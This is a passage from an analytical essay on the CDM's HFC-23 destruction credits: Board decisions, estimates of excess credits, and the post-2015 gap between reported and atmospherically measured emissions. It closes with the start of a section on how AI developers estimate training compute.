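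The Agency and the Bank also disagreed about whether the credits were worth more than the refrigerant, and each was right by its own measure. The Agency calculated that at €8 a credit and a ratio of 2.88%, a tonne of HCFC-22 brought in €2,695 in credits, while the refrigerant sold for €1,626. China's 65% tax would reduce the credit income to €943, so the Bank was right that refrigerant brought in more revenue for a Chinese plant. But the credits contributed more to profit. Raw materials cost about €1,026 a tonne, leaving €600 from the refrigerant before other costs, while destroying the waste cost about €57, leaving €886 from the credits. At the roughly €6 a credit that the Bank had agreed to pay, the credits would still have contributed slightly more, about €650.

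The Bank also argued that plants outside the CDM had higher waste ratios, citing a disputed estimate based on atmospheric measurements. Finally, it argued that no other funding existed for destroying HFC-23 in developing countries, so suspending the credits would put that destruction at risk.

Chinese and Indian producers denied manipulating their production data, according to Scientific American's *U.N. Body Probes Cases of Paying Greenhouse Gas Emitters*. Their denial addressed misreporting, but Carbon Market Watch was mainly accusing them of gaming, and its case relied on the data being broadly accurate. Pedro Martins Barata, the Board's vice-chairman, accepted that the evidence indicated a problem but said the question was whether plants were "exploiting a flaw in the methodology", which he did not regard as necessarily gaming the system.

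### The credits, the new limit and the European ban

On 26 November 2010 the Board put AM0001 on hold, told the panel to revise it, and released almost all the credits it had been holding. The meeting report lists amounts for 11 HFC-23 projects that add up to 17.8 million credits. The Board also approved requests from projects 193 and 838, but the report doesn't give the number of credits they covered. Carbon Market Watch's *UN Issues Millions of Carbon Credits* (2010) puts the total at almost 20 million, for 12 projects.

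The Board released 951,731 credits to project 767 and 797,183 to project 1105, the plants with the strongest evidence against them. Natasha Hurley of CDM Watch called it "totally incoherent" to suspend the credits during an investigation and release them as soon as the investigation found a problem. The decision makes more sense given that the panel had found fault with the rule, AM0001, but had not found that any of these plants had broken it.

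The Board refused only the Quimobásicos project in Mexico, which lost about 684,000 credits. It did so because the verifier had not dealt properly with missing monthly recalibrations of the steam meter, the electricity meter and the scales that weighed the HCFC-22, or with missing analysis of the exhaust gas during incinerator stops. A plant could therefore lose its credits for poor measurement, but not for running in whatever way earned the most credits.

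The revision took another year. The panel worked from a new 1.0% cut-off for every plant, and the Board also asked about a 1.2% alternative for plants that destroyed waste from production lines outside the CDM. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* shows how carefully the Board's advisers now looked for ways a rule could be exploited.

A plant that makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on its eligible lines would earn 702,000 more credits a year by moving from 1.0 to 1.2%, provided that it destroyed at least that much waste from its other lines, measured in tonnes of CO₂-equivalent. If its only other line made 2,000 tonnes at a ratio of 2%, that line would produce only 468,000 tonnes of waste, so the plant would get none of the extra credits. Raising that line's ratio to 3% would qualify the plant for all 702,000. (The panel wrote 2.5%, but at that ratio the waste is only 585,000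 tonnes.) This threshold would have been a notch, with a much larger reward for crossing it than the kinks in the old rules offered. The panel's draft therefore set a minimum size for the other lines, required at least one to exist already, and counted any waste they vented against the project.

The Board adopted a revised crediting method in November 2011. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011), the new method cut the credits a plant could earn by two thirds, but it did not apply to crediting periods already under way. Plants that had chosen a single ten-year period would never come under it. At the same meeting, the Board renewed the Ulsan project from 1 January 2010, which allowed the project up to 4.3 million credits under the old method.

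The European Union acted faster. Its Regulation 550/2011 barred HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market from 2013, with a final period of use ending that spring. Apart from Ulsan, plants that began a standard seven-year crediting period in 2006 or later would not have faced the 1% limit until at least 2013, so the ban affected most plants sooner than the revision did. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 update* (2011) reports that 15 countries joined Denmark in June 2011 in extending the ban to sectors outside the carbon market.

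The host countries objected to these measures. India formally protested to the UN climate secretariat over the proposal to stop the credits, according to the Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Allegation on Carbon Credits Earned by Indian Companies* (2011). A Chinese official, Xie Fei, complained in Dialogue Earth's *Struggle over super greenhouse gas* that the Board had changed the rules without consulting interested parties in China.

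### Could the Board have refused to pay?

Calel had argued that the Board would issue credits even to a plant that it knew was running only to earn them. The argument uses a two-move game in which the owner first decides whether to produce, and the Board then decides whether to issue credits.

Let E be the plant's emissions if it vents its waste, δ the share that remains after destruction, and S the harm per tonne. The owner earns π from the product and could earn π̄ elsewhere, with emissions of Ē. Destroying the waste costs C, credits sell for P each, and the owner bears only a small fraction, ε, of the harm.

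| Outcome | Owner's profit | Harm the Board wants to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Owner does not produce | π̄ − εSĒ | SĒ |
| Owner produces, Board withholds | π − εSE | SE |
| Owner produces, Board issues | π + PE(1 − δ) − C − εδSE | δSE |

Calel considers plants that are worth running only with credits and that emit more than the alternative even after destruction. The Board would prefer that the owner not produce. But once the plant is running, the Board can choose only between SE without destruction and δSE with it. Since δSE is far smaller, it issues the credits, as the owner expected. According to Calel, repeating the game doesn't help the Board, because an owner who always produces gets the best possible result every time.

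Clifford Mahlung, the Board's chairman, gave much the same reason for continuing to pay: "Without the CDM there is no incentive to incinerate HFC-23 waste gas" (CDM Executive Board, *CDM EB 58 Press Highlights*, 2010). The release of the held credits and the renewal of Ulsan also fit the model.

However, the model leaves out the extra tonne that each credit lets its buyer emit. If buyers use all the credits, the plant emits δE and the buyers emit an extra (1 − δ)E, for a total of E, which is what the plant would have emitted if the Board had refused to issue credits. The Board then loses nothing by refusing, and it might deter the next owner. Calel's result therefore depends on the Board looking only at emissions from the plant. Mahlung's remark suggests that it did, but that would be an accounting mistake that regulators can avoid.

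The model also limits the Board to paying in full or not at all. In practice, the Board could pay less. The panel assumed that running an existing incinerator cost about 1 US cent per tonne of CO₂-equivalent, so a plant limited to 1% would still make plenty of money from destruction. But an operator generating 3% might destroy only the third that earned credits and vent the rest, which AM0001 did not forbid.

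The Board did turn down Quimobásicos, and a later clarification about plants that had replaced key equipment gave it new grounds to withhold credits. Carbon Market Watch's *Small decision, big impact* reports that the Board put nine requests from seven projects, for 6.2 million credits, under review, and that one project withdrew a request for 2.8 million. The Board seems to have been willing to withhold credits when it could point to a specific rule, but not when it would have had to judge why a plant ran as it did.

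The EU's ban was closer to the refusal that Calel thought the Board could not credibly threaten. The Environmental Investigation Agency says China responded by threatening to vent all its HFC-23 unless the EU reversed the decision. Xie Fei told Dialogue Earth that a statement he made in Singapore merely reflected the views of Chinese firms and "was not a threat".

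## Estimates of how many credits were excess

Excess credits are those issued for gas that the plant would not have emitted without the CDM. Even if we knew for certain that an operator held its waste at the cut-off, we wouldn't know how many of its credits were excess. That number depends on how much HCFC-22 the plant would have made without credits and at what waste ratio, and nobody could observe either.

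Take a plant with a cap of 10,000 tonnes and a cut-off of 3%. It makes 12,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a ratio of 3%, destroys all 360 tonnes of HFC-23, and earns credits for 300. Its monitoring report would be the same in every row of this table:

| What the plant would have done without credits | HFC-23 it would have vented | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make 12,000 tonnes at 3% | 360 tonnes | Real cut is 60 tonnes larger than the credits |
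| Make 12,000 tonnes at 2.5% | 300 tonnes | Credits match the real cut |
| Make 12,000 tonnes at 2% | 240 tonnes | 20% of credits are excess |
| Make 10,000 tonnes at 1.1% | 110 tonnes | 63% are excess |
| Close | 0 | All are excess |

The plant destroyed 60 tonnes without earning credits for them. This uncredited destruction can make up for excess credits, at the same plant or another one, but only if the plant would have vented the gas in the absence of the CDM. In general,

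net excess share = 1 − (output without credits × waste ratio without credits) ÷ credited HFC-23

The published estimates differ mainly in what they put in the brackets.

### Best practice as the yardstick

In 2010 the Environmental Investigation Agency concluded that half to two-thirds of the credits were not legitimate. It compared the average cut-off of the 19 plants, 2.75%, with a best-practice ratio of 1 to 1.4%. This comparison implies that 49% of the credits were excess at a ratio of 1.4% and 64% at 1%, or 107 to 139 million of the 218 million credits issued by then.

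The 1.4% figure is well founded, since DuPont had told the CDM's advisers in 2004 that it ran at 1.374%. The 1% figure has weaker support, because the Agency inferred it from a technical report's remark that getting emissions below 1% required burning the gas. This suggested that a plant might get down to 1% without burning it.

The larger problem is that best practice is what a well-run plant could achieve, which may be far from what these plants would have done. None of the 12 plants for which Munnings and colleagues compiled ratios had a yearly figure below 1.64% from 2002 to 2004, and most were near 3%. Operators had little to gain from a lower ratio, so it seems unlikely that they would all have matched DuPont's unprompted.

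The Agency's figure is better understood as the share of credits that the Board could have avoided issuing by basing credits on best practice, as it eventually did. When the Quimobásicos project in Mexico renewed in 2013 under the new 1% limit, its expected credits were 868,313 a year, according to UNFCCC, compared with the 2.2 million that Munnings and colleagues list for its first crediting period. That is a drop of about 60%, of which lowering the cut-off from 2.44% to 1% would by itself explain 59 percentage points.

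### Where the 68% comes from

A more recent estimate of the excess from HFC-23 projects is much lower. Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, reviewed studies of six kinds of carbon project and estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real emission cuts. HFC-23 destruction had the highest share, 68.3%, which leaves 31.7% as excess.

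The HFC-23 figure is based on very few plants. Two are CDM projects, 151 and 1105, whose ratios fell when they could not earn credits. The others are in Russia. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* that waste rose there after the operators dropped the safeguards. For each plant, Probst and colleagues divided the waste it would probably have generated without credits by the waste it generated while earning them. They estimated the waste without credits from the plant's own history and from periods in which extra waste earned nothing. They then averaged the results, weighting each plant by the number of credits it was issued.

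This is a better kind of counterfactual than best practice, because it comes from the plants themselves. But there are several reasons not to apply the 68% to the whole scheme:

- The Russian plants had no cut-off during the periods in question, so their operators could gain far more from extra waste than operators under AM0001.
- The two CDM plants are in the sample because earlier researchers had noticed their uncredited periods. Project 306 also had one, in late 2007, and its ratio did not fall.
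- The formula divides by all the waste generated, although AM0001 gave no credits for waste above the cut-off.

Including project 306 would change the estimate a lot because the project was so large. If the two CDM plants had an average excess of 32%, and the Russian plants are left out, then adding project 306 with no excess would lower the average to 11%, weighted by the credits each project expected to earn per year.

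The choice of denominator also exaggerates the excess. Say project 1105 ran at 2.0% while earning credits and would otherwise have run at 1.44%, halfway between its 2002–2004 average and the 1.1% of its uncredited months. The formula gives 72%. But the plant earned credits only up to 1.64%, so the real cut was 88% of its credits. (Using 1.1% alone would give the one-third excess discussed earlier for this plant.)

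The 2024 review's estimate is also not fully independent of the original accusations, because Lambert Schneider co-wrote the review and wrote both of the underlying studies, one of them with Kollmuss.

### Twelve plants and nine answers

Munnings and colleagues asked more broadly whether the credits from 12 plants had raised or lowered total emissions between 2006 and 2013. They projected each plant's HFC-23 forward from 2002, before the CDM had approved AM0001, to estimate what the plant would have emitted without credits. They compared this estimate with the most HFC-23 for which the plant could earn credits each year. They counted any creditable amount above the estimate as excess, and any shortfall as a cut in emissions that earned no credits.

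The estimates use three projections of emissions. In the low projection, emissions rise at first and then fall, because plants install destruction units without being paid to. In the intermediate one, emissions rise 25% by 2007 and then stay level. In the high one, they nearly triple by 2013.

For each projection, they also tried three strengths of incentive. The first removes any effect of the CDM on the baseline years, the second uses the plants' actual baselines, and the third adds the assumption that projects 767 and 151 would have closed without credits. The table gives the share of credits that were excess, followed by the net effect on emissions in millions of tonnes of CO₂-equivalent.

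| | Low projection | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines unaffected by the CDM | 19%, +66 | 0%, −76 | 0%, −555 |
| Actual baselines | 28%, +118 | 14%, 0 | 0.5%, −503 |
| Actual baselines, two plants close | 33%, +147 | 20%, +40 | 7%, −430 |

Munnings and colleagues consider the middle row the most likely description of the CDM, and its intermediate projection gives a net effect of almost zero. Under that projection, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted, and received no credits for another 5,941 tonnes that they would have emitted. The often-quoted decrease of 555 million tonnes assumes an idealized CDM without perverse incentives, so it is not an estimate of what happened.

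The low projection is also doubtful, because Munnings and colleagues themselves knew of no plant in a developing country that had installed a destruction unit outside the CDM. Without the low projection's column, the table's only net increase is the 40 million tonnes at the bottom of the intermediate column.

The high projection has the opposite problem. It comes from a forecast for all developing countries, in which HCFC-22 output grows by about 26,000 tonnes a year and new plants produce HFC-23 equal to 4% of their HCFC-22 output. That adds 1,040 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, which accounts for all the growth in the projection. But new plants could not join the CDM, and Munnings and colleagues applied the growth forecast for new plants to old ones. To match the projection at their 2002 ratios, the 12 plants would have needed to make about 400,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year by 2013, whereas all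 19 CDM plants made about 335,000 tonnes in 2010.

### Why the central result is close to zero

The intermediate projection avoids both problems, but it scales up the HFC-23 that each plant emitted in 2002, when the average ratio was 3.2%. It therefore assumes that, without credits, the plants would have kept their old ratios until 2013. The critics mainly complained that the credits had stopped operators from lowering those ratios, an effect that cannot be measured with a projection that holds the ratios fixed.

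Munnings and colleagues describe 2% as a reasonable, slightly optimistic ratio for existing plants, yet their calculation does not use it. If we keep everything else in the central case and change only the average ratio, the results are:

| Assumed ratio without credits | Net excess share |
|---|---|
| 3.2%, the 2002 average | 0% |
| 2.83%, the 2012 average | 12% |
| 2.0% | 37% |
| 1.4% | 56% |
| 1.0% | 69% |

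With best-practice ratios, the model that cleared the CDM gives roughly the same answer as the Environmental Investigation Agency.

The central estimate of about zero net excess also depends on a few plants. Project 193 supplies 3,483 of the 5,941 uncredited tonnes, because its ratio was 5.80% in 2002 and the model keeps it there. The real ratio had begun to fall before the project registered, and it settled just above 3%. Most of the 3,483 tonnes are therefore gas that the plant never made, so "uncredited destruction" is the wrong name for them. They count as a benefit of the CDM only if the CDM caused the ratio to fall. Without Project 193's 3,483 tonnes, the central estimate becomes a net excess of 3,468 tonnes, or 8% of the credits.

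Two-thirds of the estimated excess comes from projects 11 and 306, the two from which the World Bank was buying. Their HCFC-22 output had roughly doubled between 2002 and the year that set their caps, but the model allows growth of only 25%. Both plants regularly exceeded their caps, so they evidently had customers for refrigerant that earned no credits, and would probably have made at least as much as their caps without them. The model seems to overstate both the excess at these two plants and the unpaid cuts at project 193, and the two errors happen to be about the same size.

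A difference in conversion factors also offsets some of the excess, regardless of how plants were run. Munnings and colleagues converted both the credits and the real cuts in HFC-23 to CO₂ using 14,800, a later estimate of the gas's warming effect, but the CDM issued 11,700 credits per tonne. If each credited tonne let buyers emit 11,700 tonnes of CO₂, while each tonne of HFC-23 kept out of the air was equivalent to 14,800 tonnes of CO₂, the worst result in the table falls from +147 million tonnes to +18 million, and the central one from zero to −129 million. The climate may therefore have benefited overall even if a fifth of the credits were excess by the CDM's own accounting.

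### How much uncredited destruction can offset

The plants' monitoring reports give better evidence of uncredited destruction than project 193's hypothetical gas does. Fang and others, cited by Munnings and colleagues, found from these reports that plants had destroyed 20% more HFC-23 than they received credits for. This fits the 2010 output figures, which were 23% above the combined caps.

The next table puts the estimates on a common scale. It uses an average cut-off of 2.75% and assumes that, without credits, plants would have produced either exactly their caps or 20% more. A negative figure means the real emissions cut exceeded the credits.

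| Ratio without credits | Basis | Output at the cap | Output 20% above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | Agency's lower figure, later CDM limit | 64% | 56% |
| 1.4% | Best practice | 49% | 39% |
| 1.9% | Equivalent to Probst and colleagues' 68% | 31% | 17% |
| 2.95% | Average of the 12 plants in 2004 | −7% | −29% |
| 3.2% | Average of the 12 plants in 2002 | −16% | −40% |

Within the first column of results, the choice of ratio changes the estimate by about 80 percentage points, while raising output by a fifth changes it by 8 to 24 points. Output matters more if we allow for closures or for growth as fast as in the high projection, but the Agency's estimate differs from the central result of Munnings and colleagues mostly because they assume different ratios. With output a fifth above the caps, excess credits equal uncredited cuts at a ratio of about 2.3%.

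Emission inventories are little help in estimating what the ratio would have been. According to *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, they long relied on a conventional assumption that plants emitted 4%, and later 3%, of their HCFC-22 output as HFC-23, rather than on measurements of particular plants.

Production in 2023 offers a rough check. SAP, the scientific panel of the Montreal Protocol, put HFC-23 emissions that year at 1.1% of HCFC-22 output. TEAP puts those emissions at about 14,000 tonnes, which implies output of about 1.3 million tonnes. Governments reported that 24,376 tonnes of HFC-23 were generated, before destruction, or about 1.9% of HCFC-22 output. The true figure could be higher, because reporting the amount generated is voluntary. Many of the plants are also newer than those in the CDM, so 1.9% is probably too low for the old plants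 around 2010.

Data from the years just after the CDM would be closer in time but harder to interpret, because operators still had some reason to produce waste. IGSD's *China HFC 23 policy brief* (2024) reports that China paid them to destroy HFC-23 from 2014 to 2019, starting at 4 renminbi per tonne of CO₂-equivalent and ending at 1.

The plants' own trend before the CDM suggests a figure in between. Excluding project 193's contribution to the decline, the average ratio fell by about 0.15 percentage points from 2002 to 2004. At that pace, it would have fallen from 2.95% in 2004 to 2.5% in 2010. This is a crude extrapolation from two years, and the decline could have slowed or sped up.

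At a rate of 2.5%, 9% of the credits would be excess if plants had produced only up to their caps. If they had produced a fifth more, the real cut in emissions would be 9% larger than the credits represent. For the whole scheme, anything from a real cut modestly larger than the credits to an excess of about 30% therefore seems plausible. By July 2015, 540 million credits had been issued, and 30% of that is about 160 million. An excess of half or more would require nearly every operator to have matched the best plants in the world without being paid to, or many of the plants to have closed.

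## Checking reports against measurements of the air

All of these estimates rely on what the plants reported. But any HFC-23 that a plant fails to destroy ends up in the atmosphere, where scientists can measure it without the operator's help.

### From air samples to a waste ratio

Monitoring stations far from any factory record how much HFC-23 the background air contains. The gas lasts for more than two centuries and spreads around the world within a year or two, so a simple budget gives the world's emissions:

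emissions = yearly increase in the atmosphere + yearly natural loss

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report for the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, put the average concentration of HFC-23 in 2023 at 36.8 parts per trillion, up 0.97 from the year before. One part per trillion of HFC-23 weighs about 12,400 tonnes, so the increase was about 12,000 tonnes. The atmosphere held about 456,000 tonnes of the gas, which has a lifetime of about 230 years, so it lost roughly 2,000 tonnes that year. Adding that loss to the increase gives emissions of about 14,000 tonnes. The panel's scientists used a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and got 14,200 ± 700 tonnes.

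Satellite data support the measurements from ground stations. From 2012 to 2024, the concentration of HFC-23 rose by an average of 1.03 parts per trillion a year in the satellite data and 1.07 at the surface. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres also rises and falls with the estimated emissions, as expected if most of the gas comes from factories in the north.

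Dividing HFC-23 emissions by HCFC-22 output gives a ratio that no operator supplied. If every plant vented all its waste and HFC-23 had no other source, this would be the industry's average waste ratio. But many plants destroy their waste, so finding the ratio for a particular group of plants requires first subtracting everyone else's emissions and output.

### The 3.7% dispute

In 2010 Stephen Montzka and others published such an estimate for plants in developing countries that were outside the CDM. Carbon Market Watch set out the calculation in its follow-up note:

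w outside the CDM = (world HFC-23 emissions − emissions reported by industrialized countries) ÷ (developing countries' HCFC-22 output − CDM plants' output)

For 2006 to 2008, the result was 3.7%, which the World Bank cited in defence of the projects. The figure mattered because extra refrigerant from a CDM plant probably replaced refrigerant made elsewhere. If the other plant would have vented 37 kg of HFC-23 per tonne, the replacement cut emissions by more than the credits claimed. If the other plant was in an industrialized country, where most plants already destroyed most of their waste, the replacement cut emissions little or not at all. Output in industrialized countries fell from 361,000 tonnes in 2000 to 292,000 in 2008, so some of the replaced refrigerant may have come from there.

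In a 2010 study, Miller and colleagues used different atmospheric measurements and estimated world emissions at 10,300 tonnes in 2007 and 10,100 in 2008, compared with 13,500 in Montzka's paper. Carbon Market Watch calculated that these lower figures would reduce the 3.7% to 2.86%.

The calculation is sensitive because every error is attributed to the small group of plants left after the subtractions. In 2008, CDM plants made about a third of the world's HCFC-22, and the other plants in developing countries made roughly 264,000 tonnes. The table uses that output to show how much the ratio would change if each assumption were wrong. Apart from Miller's estimate, the error sizes are only illustrative.

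| Assumption behind the 3.7% | Possible error | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| World emissions were 13,500 tonnes | They were 10,100 tonnes | −1.3 points |
| CDM plants destroyed all their waste | They vented a tenth of it | −0.3 |
| Governments reported HCFC-22 output accurately | Developing countries made 5% more | −0.3 |
| Plants did not release stored HFC-23 | They released 500 tonnes | −0.2 |
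| Industrialized countries reported their emissions accurately | They overstated them by 500 tonnes | +0.2 |

There were grounds for doubting each assumption. Some CDM plants apparently vented waste that earned no credits. Chinese plants had stored HFC-23 in tanks, hoping to earn credits for destroying it later. They might have released it once they learned that it would not qualify, though Carbon Market Watch admitted that this was speculative. Industrialized countries' reported emissions could be too high, because some countries may have used the conventional 4% ratio instead of measurements. Correcting for that would raise the estimated ratio at plants outside the CDM above 3.7%, while correcting for the venting or the release from tanks would lower it.

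Montzka's data also gave a ratio of only 2.9% for 2000 to 2005, and Carbon Market Watch saw no reason for it to have jumped afterwards. This evidence makes 2.86% more believable than the World Bank's higher figure, although Carbon Market Watch wanted a low figure as much as the World Bank wanted a high one.

Even so, the 2.86% estimate is further evidence against the critics' claim that at least half of the credits were excess. It is slightly above the CDM's average cut-off of 2.75%, which suggests that plants earning no credits produced about as much waste per tonne as the CDM paid for. For their ratio to have been the best-practice 1.4%, about 3,900 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, well over a third of Miller's world total, would have to have come from another source. The uncertainty is large, though, and these were not the plants that earned credits.

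### Why gaming leaves no trace in the air

Air measurements could not have revealed the gaming that critics alleged in 2010. Suppose a plant would have made 110 tonnes of HFC-23 in a year without credits, and can earn credits for up to 300 tonnes:

| What the operator does | Reported as destroyed | Reaches the air |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 110 tonnes and destroys it | 110 tonnes | 0 |
| Makes 300 tonnes for the credits and destroys it | 300 | 0 |
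| Makes and destroys 110 tonnes, but reports 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Makes 300 tonnes, vents 190, and reports destroying it all | 300 | 190 |

Measurements from a monitoring station cannot distinguish gaming (the second row) from honest destruction. They also cannot reveal invented waste, because the operator adds the same amount to the reported figures for gas generated and gas destroyed. The reports and the air measurements disagree only when an operator vents gas and claims to have destroyed it.

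There was little sign of such a mismatch while the CDM was paying. Montzka and colleagues compared the emissions inferred from the air with those expected from countries' reports and found that they differed by an average of only 700 ± 1,000 tonnes a year from 1995 to 2014. In 2010 and 2011, CDM plants reported destroying almost 10,000 tonnes a year. If they had vented much of that instead, the atmospheric measurements would have shown it.

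The 2010 analysts found gaming in reports that they assumed were true. Atmospheric measurements largely support the reports' claims that plants destroyed the gas, but this check is coarse. An error of 1,000 tonnes a year, which would have been worth 11.7 million credits annually, would be within the normal scatter.

### The gap that opened in 2015

Reported and measured emissions stopped agreeing soon after the CDM money ended. Developing countries began reporting much more destruction from 2015, and from 2017 China and India reported destroying nearly all their HFC-23 waste. Reported annual destruction, including HFC-23 that plants used as a raw material, grew by more than 15,000 tonnes. Emissions should have fallen sharply, but they rose to a record 17,300 ± 800 tonnes in 2019, according to Adam and colleagues (2024) in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali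 Amendment*. The gap between expected and observed emissions grew from almost nothing in 2014 to about 15,000 tonnes within five years.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol should have closed this gap. It required each country that ratified it to destroy HFC-23 from its HCFC and HFC factories "to the extent practicable", starting in 2020 or when it ratified, whichever was later. By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 and generating HFC-23 had ratified the amendment.

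Adam and colleagues found that emissions were still 14,000 ± 900 tonnes in 2023, five times what countries had reported for 2021. The size of the gap depends on which reports one uses. Governments reported 959 tonnes to the Montreal Protocol's secretariat for 2023, about a fifteenth of the observed amount, but those reports cover only factories that make HCFCs and HFCs. Reports to the UN climate convention can also include leaks from refrigeration, fire protection and chip making.

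The difference in tonnes is therefore a better guide than the multiple. Montzka and colleagues estimated the difference at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023. The most recent figures, in TEAP's 2026 report, are for 2024. Observed emissions were again about 14,000 tonnes, factories reported 1,003, and other known sources probably added 500 to 2,500. That leaves around 10,000 tonnes that TEAP cannot explain, equivalent to about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

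Emissions relative to HCFC-22 output show the same thing. Montzka and colleagues give a ratio of 1.1% for 2023, although their own figures, 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 and 1.175 million tonnes of HCFC-22, work out at 1.2%. Going by countries' reports, it should have been between 0.1 and 0.3%. If plants had vented all the HFC-23 they reported generating, it would have been about 2.1%. (That is a little higher than the earlier estimate of 1.9%, which used the rounded 1.1% to work out HCFC-22 output.)

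HFC-23 emissions have fallen since the peak. From 2019 to 2023, they dropped from about 1.7% of HCFC-22 output to 1.2%, while that output rose 15%.

### Where the missing gas could come from

Montzka and colleagues say the cause remains unclear and name three possibilities: plants destroyed less HFC-23 than their governments reported, a known source emits more than anyone thought, or an unidentified source exists.

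TEAP has looked hard for other sources and found mostly small ones. Turning HCFC-22 into the raw materials for PTFE and similar plastics produces an estimated 100 to 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. HCFC-22 leaking from old refrigerators and air conditioners contains about 27 tonnes as an impurity. Some other gases break down into HFC-23 in the atmosphere, but laboratory work published in 2025 halved the upper limit for this source, to about 215 tonnes.

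One less obvious way HFC-23 could escape is in the hydrochloric acid that HCFC-22 plants make as a by-product and sell. Each tonne of HCFC-22 yields about 3 tonnes of acid at typical strength. If the acid contained 0.02% HFC-23, about 700 tonnes of the gas a year could leave the factories dissolved in it, which meters at the plants' vents would not record. The gas could then escape later, for instance from a customer's metal-cleaning vats.

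Deliberate uses of HFC-23 are also too small to explain the gap. Countries reported consuming about 2,200 tonnes in 2024, and most of the gap would remain even if all of it had escaped that year. TEAP found no significant new source since 2015 and no change in production processes that would explain the timing.

Secret HCFC-22 production is another possibility, but it would have to be very large. At a waste ratio of 3%, and without any destruction, 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23 would require about 330,000 tonnes of unreported HCFC-22. That is more than a quarter of reported world output, and somebody would have to buy or use it.

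The most likely explanation is therefore that plants destroyed less than governments reported, especially since the gap appeared just as reported destruction rose. But countries reported destroying or using about 23,000 tonnes in 2023, so even if the whole gap were gas that plants had falsely claimed to destroy, they would still have destroyed or used more than 10,000 tonnes.

A false total does not prove that anyone lied. An incinerator may be out of service for longer than the records show, or a company may estimate its emissions from the unit's design performance. India reported exactly zero emissions from its five facilities in 2023, a total that would be false if any of them had emissions on even one day. TEAP could not confirm that all countries calculate their emissions in the same way, or fully explain why average emissions per plant varied so much between countries.

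Operators' incentives had also reversed. Under the CDM they earned more by reporting more waste, but under the Kigali Amendment destruction is mainly a cost, so an operator gains by venting gas and reporting that it was destroyed. The gain is modest, because at the running cost of 8 cents per credit that Carbon Market Watch used in 2010, destroying 10,000 tonnes a year would cost the whole industry about $9 million. With so little to gain, neglect is about as plausible a cause as fraud.

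### From a region to a plant

Background stations can measure the world's emissions but not locate them. Locating them requires a station close enough to factories that the concentration jumps when the wind blows from the factories. Scientists then trace the air backwards with a weather model and look for the pattern of emissions that best reproduces the jumps.

The most important of these stations is at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, downwind of eastern China. The table compares results from Gosan and from stations in Europe and Australia with what countries reported. Montzka and colleagues compiled the figures, which are for 2023 unless marked otherwise.

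| Region | Inferred from the air (tonnes) | Reported (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern China | 5,600 ± 700 | 900, for all of China |
| South Korea | 230 ± 20 | Under 10 |
| Western Japan | 100 ± 70 | Under 10, for all of Japan |
| North Korea | 10 ± 10 | 8 |
| North-western Europe | 150 ± 40 | 20 (2022) |
| Australia | 25 | 55 |

Eastern China accounts for about 40% of the global gap. Its emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2019 to 4,600 in 2021, then rose slowly. Measurements at a station in Guangzhou gave an average of 6,700 ± 3,100 tonnes for 2021 and 2022, which is consistent with the Gosan measurements but too imprecise to add much.

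It is easy to mistake a difference in scope for a false report. Air measurements put South Korea's emissions at 230 tonnes, more than twenty times the figure for its factories. South Korea's submission to the climate convention for 2022, as TEAP tabulates it, also lists about 184 tonnes from refrigeration, fire protection and electronics, which would explain most of the 230. A difference in scope cannot explain China's gap unless thousands of tonnes escape from uses that nobody has counted.

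The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, or 43% of the world total. Nobody has located the other 8,100 tonnes. The countries with no recent atmospheric estimates are Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia and the United States. They accounted for only about 7% of the HFC-23 that governments reported generating in 2023, or 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had vented all of it, more than 6,000 tonnes would still be unaccounted for. That gas must come from parts of China or Japan that the stations cannot observe, from waste that no government reported, or from other sources.

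Even a good regional estimate seldom identifies the plant responsible. China reported emissions from 23 facilities in 2023, and the Gosan data cannot show which of them failed to destroy their waste. To test a single factory, researchers can release a known amount of another gas beside it and measure both gases downwind. The wind dilutes the gases equally, so researchers can calculate the factory's emissions from the ratio between them and the amount released. But they have to know which factory to test, and they need access to the site or its surroundings.

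Identifying the site can lead to lower emissions. According to TEAP, one notable source was a plant in Belgium that made fluorinated chemicals by electrolysis, and its operator cut emissions significantly after the plant was identified. The plant closed in 2025.

More monitoring stations would narrow the search for sources of HFC-23 in regions that have few. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties to the Montreal Protocol, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, asked the scientific panel for more analysis of HFC-23 and encouraged countries to share atmospheric data voluntarily. They also discussed new stations in these regions, but could not agree on the arrangements for countries that would host them.

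## What AI developers report about training compute, and why they might misreport it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. No monitoring station can measure it, so outsiders mostly depend on the developer to report it. The developer usually calculates the number rather than measuring it directly, and the result depends on which inputs it chooses and what it decides to count.

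### Two formulas

The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, describes two common methods. The first works from the model:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

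The second method works from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, the run took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can do up to 989 trillion operations a second. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35%, the answer would have been 4.6 × 10²³.

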